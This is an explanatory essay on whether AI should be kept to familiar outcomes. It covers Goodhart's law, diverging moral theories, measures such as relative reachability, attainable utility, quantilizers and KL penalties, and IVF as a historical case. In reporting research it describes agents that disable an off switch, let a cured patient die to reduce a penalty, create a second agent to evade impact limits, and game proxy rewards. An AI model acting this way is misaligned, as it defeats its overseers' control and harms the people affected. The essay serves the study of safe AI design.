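# Whether the large benefits of AI require outcomes unlike anything people know

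## The proposal to keep AI within familiar outcomes, and the dispute over its cost

An outcome-conservative AI avoids plans whose results would be far from anything people have experienced, or needs special permission to carry them out. Several AI safety researchers have proposed this kind of caution for systems powerful enough to reshape whole societies. They reason that people have fairly settled values about the sort of world they know, in that different reasonable accounts of what people want lead to the same judgments about it. For very different worlds, those accounts lead to conflicting judgments, and it becomes unclear what it would even mean for the AI to have done well. People hope that powerful AI will end disease, aging and poverty, and perhaps correct moral wrongs that the present generation tolerates, and some of these hopes describe a world in which nobody has ever lived. The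 objection to the proposal is that if most of the benefit of AI depends on such unfamiliar outcomes, a cautious AI gives up most of it.

### Goodhart's law, with and without a true objective

The case for caution grew out of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, as Manheim and Garrabrant report in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The Inexact Sciences' online essay *Surrogation* quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charlie Steiner gives the example of a school test in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI systems that learn human values. Suppose the scores on a short test of 100 questions track how much students know. If a government then changes its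 schools in whatever way raises the scores, the schools will end up teaching only those 100 answers, and education will get worse as scores rise. The test was a decent proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people wanted until the government optimized for it.

AI systems have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by collecting reward, but nobody can write down a reward that perfectly captures a complicated real task, so the reward is a proxy. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure the damage done when training pushes the proxy past a critical point and performance on the real task starts to fall.

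In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a rough account of why strong optimization for a proxy could make outcomes worse rather than simply stop improving them. The proxy is correlated with the true value of outcomes over the limited range of cases where anyone has compared the two. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, and somewhere in that space the correlation breaks down. There, a top score on the proxy carries no information about true value, so the expected value is that of an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith does not regard this argument as airtight. Someone still has to show when and why the correlation fails.

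Steiner thinks V does not exist, at least not in the exact form this account needs. No brain contains a written formula that ranks every possible world. To infer what a person wants, an observer has to decide what counts as the person, what to do when she contradicts herself, and how to extend her past choices to new circumstances. Two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant addict's behavior, yet one can model him as wanting heroin and the other as wanting to be rid of it. Steiner therefore restates the law without V: if an AI pushes the world to be extremely good on one interpretation of human values, the result will often be bad on other interpretations.

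The restatement changes which remedies are possible. A school board can write a better test, but more data about the addict will not reveal which interpretation of her is true. She may have a view about how others ought to interpret her, and Steiner wants AI systems to learn and respect such views.

### Where moral views part

The idea that interpretations agree about familiar outcomes and diverge about unfamiliar ones owes much to Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). Alexander notes that people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Correlated measures of happiness also have different top scorers. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask how much positive emotion people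 feel, and African countries when surveys ask how meaningful life is.

The word "happiness" is still useful. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Children learn the word from clear cases like this, which do not settle whether happiness is satisfaction with one's life or good feeling. Two children may therefore learn slightly different concepts, agree on 99.9% of the questions they encounter, and disagree only on questions like whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

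Alexander thinks that people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, agree with religious believers and with deontologists, who put rules first, that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. A moral theory that got these cases wrong would never have attracted followers. But if each group followed its principle to the end, in a world where technology allows nearly anything, the utilitarian would fill the universe with "rats on heroin" and the believer would have everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Neither would accept the other's result as second best. Alexander compares the moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line runs to Richmond and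 the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

The split also occurs within individuals. Alexander describes his own moral sense as an instruction to follow all the lines at once, which works well until they separate and every destination feels wrong. One of his examples shows how a new capability can cause the separation. While creating people is slow and difficult, a utilitarian doesn't have to decide whether creating more of them is good. If it becomes easy, utilitarians must choose between filling the world with people and ceasing to have any, and Alexander finds both awful.

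The argument has two limits. Alexander addresses it to people who, like him, think morality depends on human moral concepts. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of those concepts can answer that the AI should simply do what is right, however strange it looks. The map also has no scale, so it shows that the lines separate somewhere but not whether a world without cancer, for example, lies before West Oakland or well past it.

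Carlsmith discusses the same passage and asks whether people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough. He considers this possible, but calls it a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize bliss, and negative utilitarians, who want to eliminate suffering, have similar brains and even read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty one. Still, Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given such power, would produce a future much better than a worthless one, so two futures might differ greatly and both be tolerable.

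### No hidden paradise

In the closing post of his series, Steiner argues that an AI that learns human values should be conservative about pushing the world into conditions where models of human preference all start to disagree. In his view, the whole notion of a human preference fails there, and that failure is bad in itself. He rejects the idea, which some readers of Alexander might hold, that far beyond familiar conditions there is an "indescribable heavenworld", a supremely good world that human judgment is too limited to recognize. The AI could learn to be cautious about such conditions from people, without having the caution imposed as a rule, since most people, if asked, would say that they do not want to live in whatever extreme world somebody could extract from a model of their wishes.

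The phrase "indescribable heavenworld" inverts one from Armstrong (2019). *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* asked whether a world could be terrible in a way that even an honest and very capable AI could not explain to people. Armstrong thought not. Human values are vague and changeable, but they come from humans, so any procedure that shows a world violates them should also give at least a partial account of which value it violates. If no such account is possible even in outline, it is hard to see what the violation is. Steiner applies the same reasoning to good worlds, arguing that a good future must be good for reasons a person could come to understand, perhaps only after long thought and with the help of tools.

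That last allowance is generous, and it makes Steiner's conclusion narrower than it first appears. He argues only against worlds that nobody could ever come to see as good, not against new ones that people would approve of once they understood them. Both kinds are unfamiliar, so a rule that keeps an AI away from everything unfamiliar would forbid many outcomes that he gives no argument against.

A reader of Alexander's essay suggested a rule based on disagreement instead. The rule uses a list of plausible accounts of human values, U₁ to Uₙ, scaled so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases. It selects the plan whose lowest expected score across the accounts is highest, which means maximizing the minimum of E[Uᵢ]. Suppose two accounts both give ordinary life a score of 10. A plan that scores 1,000 on one and −1,000 on the other loses to ordinary life, while a plan that scores 14 and 12 beats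 it, however novel the plan is. Provided that ordinary life remains an option, the rule never picks a plan with a lower expected score than ordinary life on any of the accounts. This protection depends on how good the list of accounts is and on whether a strange world can be scored at all, which Steiner doubts. Other proposals penalize a plan for how much it changes, whether or not anyone would object to the change.

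### What caution might cost

Steiner discusses proposals to limit an AI's side effects, to make it optimize only mildly, or to stop it from gaining too much power. Most of these work by completely blocking some of the ways an AI could lead to unfamiliar outcomes. He grants that this may be a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to carry out "renovations to the galaxy". The concession also applies to any improvement large enough to take people beyond what they know. Nor do these limits guarantee safety, since many bad outcomes are familiar.

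The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservatism (AI)* page lists Steven Byrnes's work among such proposals, and Byrnes has described how an AI's caution could fail to keep people safe. An AI that rejects every uncertain plan may end up doing nothing, which is harmless except in an emergency. But its developers want a useful product, so they will gradually reduce its caution until it starts to act, and by then nobody will know whether enough caution remains to protect anyone.

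A reader who commented on Steiner's closing post made a more basic objection, that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past anyway, especially when people want AI to invent new technology. An instruction to stay within known conditions then rules out every plan, including doing nothing. At most, people can instruct the AI to prefer less strange outcomes, which requires some way of comparing them. The same reader agreed with Steiner about strange outcomes that someone has selected precisely because they exploit weaknesses in human judgment. This seems to be the most useful part of the exchange. A new drug changes the world as a side effect of curing somebody, whereas an optimizer searching for the highest score on a model of human happiness seeks out cases where the model is no longer accurate. Caution is far more valuable against that kind of search than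 against a new drug.

Both sides of the dispute have a reasonable case. Those who think keeping AI within familiar outcomes would give up little point out that most of what people ask of AI is for more people to have what some already have: health into old age, enough money, safety and free time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's "common-sense utopia", a rich, free, peaceful and happy future that most people today would approve of, consists largely of such things. On this view, an AI could work for decades on spreading the best of present life before it ran out of familiar improvements.

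People who think caution would forgo large benefits reply that accident and lack of means set the present limits of human life. Nobody chose, for example, that everyone should grow frail and die within about a century. An AI that treats familiar conditions as safe may also help preserve wrongs that people have not yet noticed. Even improvements that look ordinary one at a time could have an unprecedented combined effect if they came together, as in the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of up to a century of biological progress in five to ten years. This position requires only the belief that people would generally approve of some untried worlds once they understood them.

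The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether poverty could be ended while the rest of life stayed much as it was. It is also about value, specifically how much better anything could be than a healthy and prosperous version of the present. Neither question has a general answer, which is a reason to look at particular gains one by one.

### Novel means, novel ends and five questions

The complaint that every option is unfamiliar fails to separate new means from new ends. Suppose doctors edit the genes of an embryo that carries a serious inherited disease, and the result is a healthy child. The method has hardly any precedent, but the result is familiar. A population that does not age would be a new end, even if people reached it through diet and exercise, because nobody has lived in one. Settled values can guide an AI that pursues the healthy child, provided the method does only what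 it should, but they give much less guidance about a society without old age, however safe the treatment. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a new method can also bring new ends. An edited gene, for example, may pass to descendants who never agreed to it.

Five questions help to place a given gain. Most of the answers come in degrees.

1. Has anyone lived with the result? It is enough that some people have, even if most have not. A life without hunger is new to a person who has always been poor and familiar to humanity. But a few cases do not make a society. There are people over 100, and there has never been a country in which most people were.

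2. Do people approve of it when someone describes it to them? Armstrong gives a reason for care here. On many subjects people have no firm values until somebody puts the problem to them, and the values they then form depend on how it was put. He mentions the well-known case of Soviet and American journalists: Americans were readier to let Soviet reporters into the United States if an interviewer had first asked them about American reporters in the Soviet Union. Approval counts for more when it survives several different descriptions.

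3. Do different accounts of value agree on it? This is Alexander's test, and approval alone does not pass it. A commenter on Armstrong's post brings up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its members content and suppresses their individuality. The inhabitants approve. An account of value based on contentment endorses their world, and one based on freedom condemns it.

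4. What else changes with it? Industrial farming delivered cheap meat, which people knew and wanted, and along with it a treatment of animals on a scale that no earlier generation had needed to judge. An outcome can look familiar only because the description stops too soon.

5. How fast does it come, and can people undo it? Another reader of Alexander's essay observed that societies have so far extended their moral codes slowly, by leaning a little over the edge of the world they knew and revising old rules to fit the new cases. A gradual change gives them time to do this, and a reversible one lets them retreat if they dislike what they find. When a change is both sudden and permanent, everything rests on a judgment that people made before anyone had lived with the result.

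## How to measure how far an outcome lies from familiar conditions

The five questions above suit a person who is judging one gain at a time. An AI system that compares thousands of plans needs a number for each of them. Most proposals produce one by subtracting a familiarity penalty, an amount that grows with the distance between a plan and some baseline:

score = reward − λ × distance from the baseline

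The baseline is the state or behavior that counts as distance zero, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much distance matters. Byrnes worries about developers gradually reducing an AI's caution, which they could do by lowering λ. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) add that the useful range of λ may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the system from doing nothing to doing harm.

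Stuart Armstrong gives an example of what a distance measure must do. An AI has watched surgeons cut out tumors and has learned that an operation scores higher the fewer cancerous cells remain. It can use a scalpel as the surgeons did, remove the tumor more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The acid scores highest because it leaves no cancerous cells. Pure imitation of the surgeons is safe but can never do much better than they did. A good measure would place the laser close to the operations the AI has watched and the acid far from them, although the AI has seen neither method used.

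Researchers have tried to measure this distance by comparing the options an action leaves open, the action itself, the state it leads to, or the evaluations from several models of human values.

### Lost and changed options

Dissolving a patient closes off many possible futures, and removing a tumor closes off very few. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a measure on this difference. They write R(x; y) for how easily an agent in state x can reach state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if the route is long or uncertain. The relative reachability distance between the current state s and the baseline state b is the average loss of reachability over all states z, where |S| is the number of states:

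distance(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ_z max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

A simpler rule would base the penalty only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. The penalty would then be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither act is reversible.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaced states with goals. Let V_r(s) be the most reward an agent could collect from state s if its goal were r. Attainable utility preservation averages the change over a set of N goals:

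distance(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ_r |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses, which gives the agent a reason not to gather power. The goals need not matter to anyone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents in small grid worlds avoided side effects by preserving their ability to pursue randomly chosen goals, without being told what counted as a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented a set of larger test environments and judged that both measures needed more research before they could work in big, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complex simulations.

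The results depend heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, averaging 20 runs for each combination of baseline and measure. They used a scale where 1 was the behavior they wanted and 0 was the behavior they wanted to avoid. In a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, agents using either measure scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, because they took a dish off the belt to prevent the irreversible change of a customer eating it. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, most versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. The "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, gave the best results. With it, both measures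 did well in these two worlds and in a third with a box to push.

Suppose a patient would die without an AI's help. An AI that measures distance from a world without itself could cure her, collect the reward and then let her die to reduce that distance. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes this incentive but assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes whenever the driver does nothing, so an AI driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Stopping halfway through an operation would be similarly dangerous.

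A measure can also penalize either losses of ability alone or every change. In a world with an off switch, using the never-acted baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for every change left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing every change makes it harder for an agent to do good. An agent can evade both versions because they measure only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe how an agent that must not increase its own power can create a second agent outside its control and let that one act.

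### Distance from usual behavior

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which stays close to what people already do, without regard to consequences. It starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as everything surgeons do in a given situation, ranks these actions by the proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top-scoring tenth. With q = 1, it imitates D, and as q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-scoring action in D.

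This gives a guarantee that takes two lines to derive. A quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, so its probability of taking action a is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm h(a) that each action causes and adding up gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

If one surgical action in 10,000 ends in disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes disaster at most once in 1,000 actions, even if nobody has defined disaster in advance.

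Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization protects overall performance if the proxy can greatly overrate an action but not greatly underrate one. If surgeons also do things whose large benefits the score misses, the top-scoring fraction of their actions may leave those out, and then only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey also ran three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer learned to make it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimizer on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The pinball game was the only task where the theory's guarantee applied.

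*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Developers of language models commonly use a related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. For a new distribution P and a baseline P₀, it is

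KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ_a P(a) × log(P(a)/P₀(a))

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes common. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in ten adds only about 1.06 to the divergence, using natural logarithms. A quantilizer with q at about 0.35 can diverge equally far from the baseline while keeping that action's probability below three in a million. The quantilizer's limit therefore gives much stronger protection against rare disasters.

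In the cancer task, both methods rule out the acid because no surgeon uses it. If no surgeon in the record used a laser, both methods rule out the laser too, for the same reason. The quantilizer cannot pick it, and a plan that includes it has infinite KL divergence.

### Unfamiliar results

A measure can instead look at the state that an action produces. If p(s) is the probability of state s according to a model trained on past states, then −log p(s) is a natural distance, since it is large when the state is rare. Such probabilities are hard to estimate for anything complicated. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error in their place. They train a small network to predict how a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers, represents ordinary answers internally. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the penalty is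 the squared error:

score = reward − λ × ‖prediction − actual representation‖²

A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the researchers submitted the one with the highest score. On school mathematics, selection by the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers rose to 512, an example of Goodhart's law. With the penalty added, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning problems, accuracy ended at 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the reward model and the penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone.

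These effects are large, but the task suits the method. A correct answer to a school problem usually looks like other correct answers, and in the examples that Yu and colleagues discuss, the penalty partly reflected whether an answer followed the required format. The result gives little guidance about cases where the best option is unlike anything seen before.

For the world as a whole, Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested describing a state by billions of features. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples, and they write one version of the distance as the expected size of the largest change in any feature:

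distance(s, b) = E[max_i |φ_i(s) − φ_i(b)|]

where φ_i is the value of feature i. The choice of features decides everything. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's warning about an AI that measures impact by the mass it displaces. Such an AI would worry about a slight shift in the Earth's orbit over a billion years, and beside that the death of every human being would be trivial.

Armstrong also uses features to handle the cancer task. Patients who had successful operations tended to survive for years, thank the surgeon and pay more taxes. They also complained about pain and were more prone to dementia, because they lived long enough to develop it. An AI that tries to preserve this whole pattern will reject the acid and accept the laser. But if it follows the pattern too strictly, it will deliberately cause some pain, leave the risk of dementia unchanged and prod patients to thank it. Armstrong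 proposes that people tell the AI which features it may ignore or change. The AI then improves the good features only until the pattern starts to break down, for example when "not in pain" turns into "drugged at every moment".

### Disagreement between models of human values

The last approach applies Steiner's worry directly: an outcome is far away if different models of what people want disagree about it. Suppose the models give an outcome o the scores U₁(o) to Uₙ(o) on a common scale. Their standard deviation σ(o), a measure of how widely they spread, can serve as the distance:

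score(o) = average of the Uᵢ(o) − k × σ(o)

where k plays the role of λ. Take three models, based on the patient's health, the patient's wishes and the count of cancerous cells, and let each give a score from 0 to 10. If the scalpel gets 6, 6 and 6, the laser 8, 7 and 8, and the acid 0, 0 and 10, then with k = 1 the final scores are 6 for the scalpel, 7.2 for the laser and −1.4 for the acid. The AI chooses the laser.

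This method, like the worst-case rule from Alexander's reader, depends on a good collection of models. Models that learned from the same data can share a mistake, and then they will all give a terrible outcome a high score. If all three models had counted cancerous cells, all three would have scored the acid highest.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a penalty that uses several judges on language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Such tests are still uncommon. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of these agents by evaluating finished systems. Overman and Bayati add up how much each judge's score qᵢ for an action a differs from its score for a cautious baseline action a₀:

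distance(a) = Σ_i |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Their method also adjusts λ as it goes along, to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

One test used a text adventure game that records unethical acts, with a stronger Claude model as the player and five weaker ones as judges. Over 10 runs of 100 steps, the unrestricted player committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% with no measurable loss of reward, which averaged 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 the player earned by always taking the safest action.

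The other test used 300 real programming problems, in which the agent's most thorough solution sometimes contained a deliberate flaw. Here safety was expensive:

| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

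A judge that could reliably spot flaws would have done better, by taking the thorough solution in the 45% of cases where it was sound and the minimal one otherwise. If sound and flawed solutions solve problems equally often, this judge would have solved nearly 20% of the problems without using any flawed solutions. The 5% target solved 14.7 percentage points fewer problems than always taking the thorough solution. On this estimate, a little over a third of that loss came from the judges' failure to distinguish good unusual solutions from bad ones, and the rest came from rejecting flawed solutions that still solved the problem. Overman and Bayati also caution that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

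### How much limited optimization can gain

All these measures have drawbacks, which designers could avoid if they could write a good enough objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers could not write one for a very capable AI. In their model, the designers fix a proxy objective once, before the AI learns about its environment. The proxy scores only outcomes, regardless of how they came about. The AI then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They also assume that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, or about which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about.

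Two levels of value mark out what counts as a catastrophe. V₀ is the most that a policy can achieve without any knowledge of the environment or of human wishes. Marklund and colleagues compare it to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, and they treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. V̄ is the average true value that results when a capable AI pursues the best goal that anyone could choose without information about human wishes. They take it to be close to zero, since nearly all possible outcomes are worthless. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true values:

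information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of true value around V̄, and the KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. This factor is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The number p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. Most outcomes will turn out to be impossible, and the designers do not know which, so they need a list of about 1/p safe ones. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might have millions or billions of entries.

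The theorem does not give those sizes. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001 and p at one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which designers could conceivably provide. For the bound to reach terabytes for each outcome, the 0.001 would have to shrink to a decimal with trillions of zeros. The independence assumption is also severe, because people who value one patient's recovery will generally value the next one's. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but argue that this helps little, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The case for a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are, which is a premise of the argument. Experiments support the argument's general direction. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language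 models in an older set of grid worlds, concludes that such failures are a structural consequence of capable models optimizing proxies.

The same work also has a positive result, called "Goldilocks' Law". Suppose a KL penalty keeps the AI near the best of the uninformed policies, and some of those policies have a chance of turning out better than others. Then for any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy and some strength of optimization that yields an expected value above V₀. A limited amount of optimization can therefore improve on the starting point, though too much brings catastrophe.

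The law does not specify how large the gain is. An AI that improved the world by a thousandth of a percent would satisfy it, and so would one that ended most disease. The law guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but gives no method for finding it or the right penalty strength. The penalty applies to policies, so the gains may or may not lie within familiar conditions.

### A new drug that cures every patient

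Suppose the AI in Armstrong's task finds a fourth option, a new drug that cures every patient without side effects. Millions of people already know what it is like to be well after cancer, so for each patient this is a novel means to a familiar end. The measures treat it very differently:

| Measure | Laser | Acid | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (losses only) | Near | Far | Near |
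| Attainable utility (all changes) | Near | Far | Possibly far |
| Quantilizer or KL penalty | Ruled out if no surgeon used it | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Unfamiliarity of the result | Near | Far | Near for one patient, far for a population |
| Spread among value models | Small | Large | Small |

Methods based on usual behavior make the most obvious mistake, rejecting the drug because no surgeon has given it and ignoring the patient's recovery. Designers could widen the trusted distribution to include pharmaceutical research, but such a drug could still be rare within it. If one research program in a million finds such a drug, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to choose that program reliably, which raises the bound on expected harm a millionfold.

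Attainable utility preservation may penalize the drug for a different reason. An AI that can cure anyone can also pursue many other goals more easily, and the measure penalizes that gain in ability. Lindner and colleagues criticize impact penalties in general on the same grounds: if an AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, such a penalty would discourage it. The sum that Overman and Bayati use has this flaw too, because it counts a rise in a value model's score as heavily as a fall. If the three value models above give the drug 10, 9 and 10, its distance from the scalpel is 11, compared with 5 for the laser and 16 for the acid. The standard deviation of the same three scores is under 0.5, so a penalty on disagreement would not rule out the drug.

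How unfamiliar an outcome looks depends on the scale at which it is measured. One patient who recovers from cancer looks like many others, but a country in which nobody dies of cancer would have death rates and pension costs outside anything on record. People may need to think about such a change, but its distance from familiar conditions doesn't show whether it is bad.

The drug also supports the earlier objection that people want AI to invent things, and inventions are unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues found this problem even in mathematics exercises. They judged that an earlier method blocked better answers that were only slightly unusual, because it kept the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the usual one. A natural reply is to penalize strange results but not strange methods. The AI could then use any chemistry, as long as the patients ended up in a condition that people know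 and approve of.

This reply works for the drug as described because the description includes the result. In practice, someone has to predict the result, and predictions are least reliable for the newest methods. A quantilizer needs no prediction, which is why it can offer its guarantee but also why it can't pick out good ideas. A penalty on results has to treat an untested drug as uncertain until there is evidence, and the penalty can shrink as trials succeed.

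Some harms also don't show in the final result. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on system administration and customer service tasks with rules of conduct, such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents rewarded only for outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. When training also penalized each violation, success stayed high and almost no attempts broke the rules. In a more realistic test, the penalized agents took about three times as many productive actions as the others. The penalties applied only to particular bad acts, so they limited the agents' methods without penalizing new approaches for being new. If researchers tested a cure on people without their consent, the patients it cured would be just as healthy, so only a rule about how the cure was developed would count against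 it.

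## In vitro fertilisation and industrialisation: past changes judged in hindsight

Unlike the imaginary cancer drug, past changes have results that people have lived with, so people can check whether a penalty on the unfamiliar would have been a good reason to hold them back. In vitro fertilization (IVF) changed how some people have children, and British industrialization changed how nearly everybody lived. Most people today approve of IVF, and few would go back to life before industry. Intensive animal farming also departed from what was familiar, but opinion about it is much more divided.

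### A new way to have a familiar child

In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's womb. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on July 25, 1978, after years of argument. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report to the US health department (HEW), traces the American debate to 1971, when the biologist James Watson warned Congress that such research could lead to attempts to clone people. A year later, the editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called for a moratorium.

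Leon Kass, a biologist and philosopher, made one of the broadest objections. In *Making Babies* (1972) he wrote that the technological conquest of nature would someday "train its guns against the commanding officer, man himself". After Brown's birth, Kass (1979) recalled having concluded that it would be foolish to acquire and use the new powers over reproduction. He also asked whether IVF amounted to unethical experiments on the unborn. Doctors could learn whether IVF harmed children only by using it to produce some, and those children could not consent to the risk.

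Witnesses at the board's hearings also said that researchers would discard embryos, that the children would face stigma, and that surrogate motherhood, cloning and human–animal hybrids might follow. The worry about safety was reasonable at the time. The British team behind Brown's birth had reported only four pregnancies and two births from 32 attempted embryo transfers, and scientists had done very little research on monkeys.

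Evidence of public opinion on IVF before 1978 is limited. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Gallup polled 2,684 Americans less than two weeks after Brown's birth. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 60% favored IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

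The two polls asked different questions, so the apparent sudden change in opinion may reflect their wording. Gallup's gave people a reason to oppose IVF (it was "not natural") and a reason to support it (it would let childless couples have a child). Armstrong's warning about how wording shapes new opinions applies to both polls. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the public approved of IVF at once, and that commentators who expect people to get used to cloning and "designer babies" cite a turnaround that never happened. The answers may also differ because IVF was still only an idea in 1969 but had produced a healthy baby by the time of the 1978 poll.

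The media contributed to some of the later approval. Dow's *Looking into the Test Tube* describes a British documentary whose producer set out to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. It aired when Brown was six weeks old, too late to explain Gallup's figures.

The Ethics Advisory Board summarizes a Harris survey of 1,501 American women from the same month, most of whom approved of IVF's result but wanted more evidence about the method. About 85% said IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children, but 63% wanted to ban it as standard practice until research had shown whether it raised the risk of birth defects. Only 24% wanted it available immediately.

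Since then, IVF has become ordinary. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) describes a study that estimated 10 to 13 million IVF births between 1978 and 2018. ARC Fertility, whose founder worked on the study, puts the total at about 15 million by 2024. In the United States, IVF accounted for 95,860 births in 2023, or 2.6% of the total, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025). *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF as a treatment for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. When Pew Research Center (2024) asked Americans about access to IVF, 70% called it a good thing, 8% a bad thing, and 22% were unsure.

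The objection about embryos has lasted much better than the one about the children's health. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found in 2024 that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% accepted destroying the frozen embryos it produces, and 43% thought it wrong. Kass's fear about where such powers lead is harder to assess. Witnesses predicted that surrogate motherhood and human cloning would follow, but only surrogate motherhood has.

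The effect of a familiarity penalty on IVF would have depended on what the penalty measured. A penalty on unusual methods would have blocked the first birth, since no doctor had produced a child this way before. A penalty on unusual results would have required predicting the results. A healthy baby is a familiar outcome, but in 1977 nobody knew how likely one was. A penalty on disagreement between moral views would have counted against IVF then, and still would now, because those views differ on the loss of embryos.

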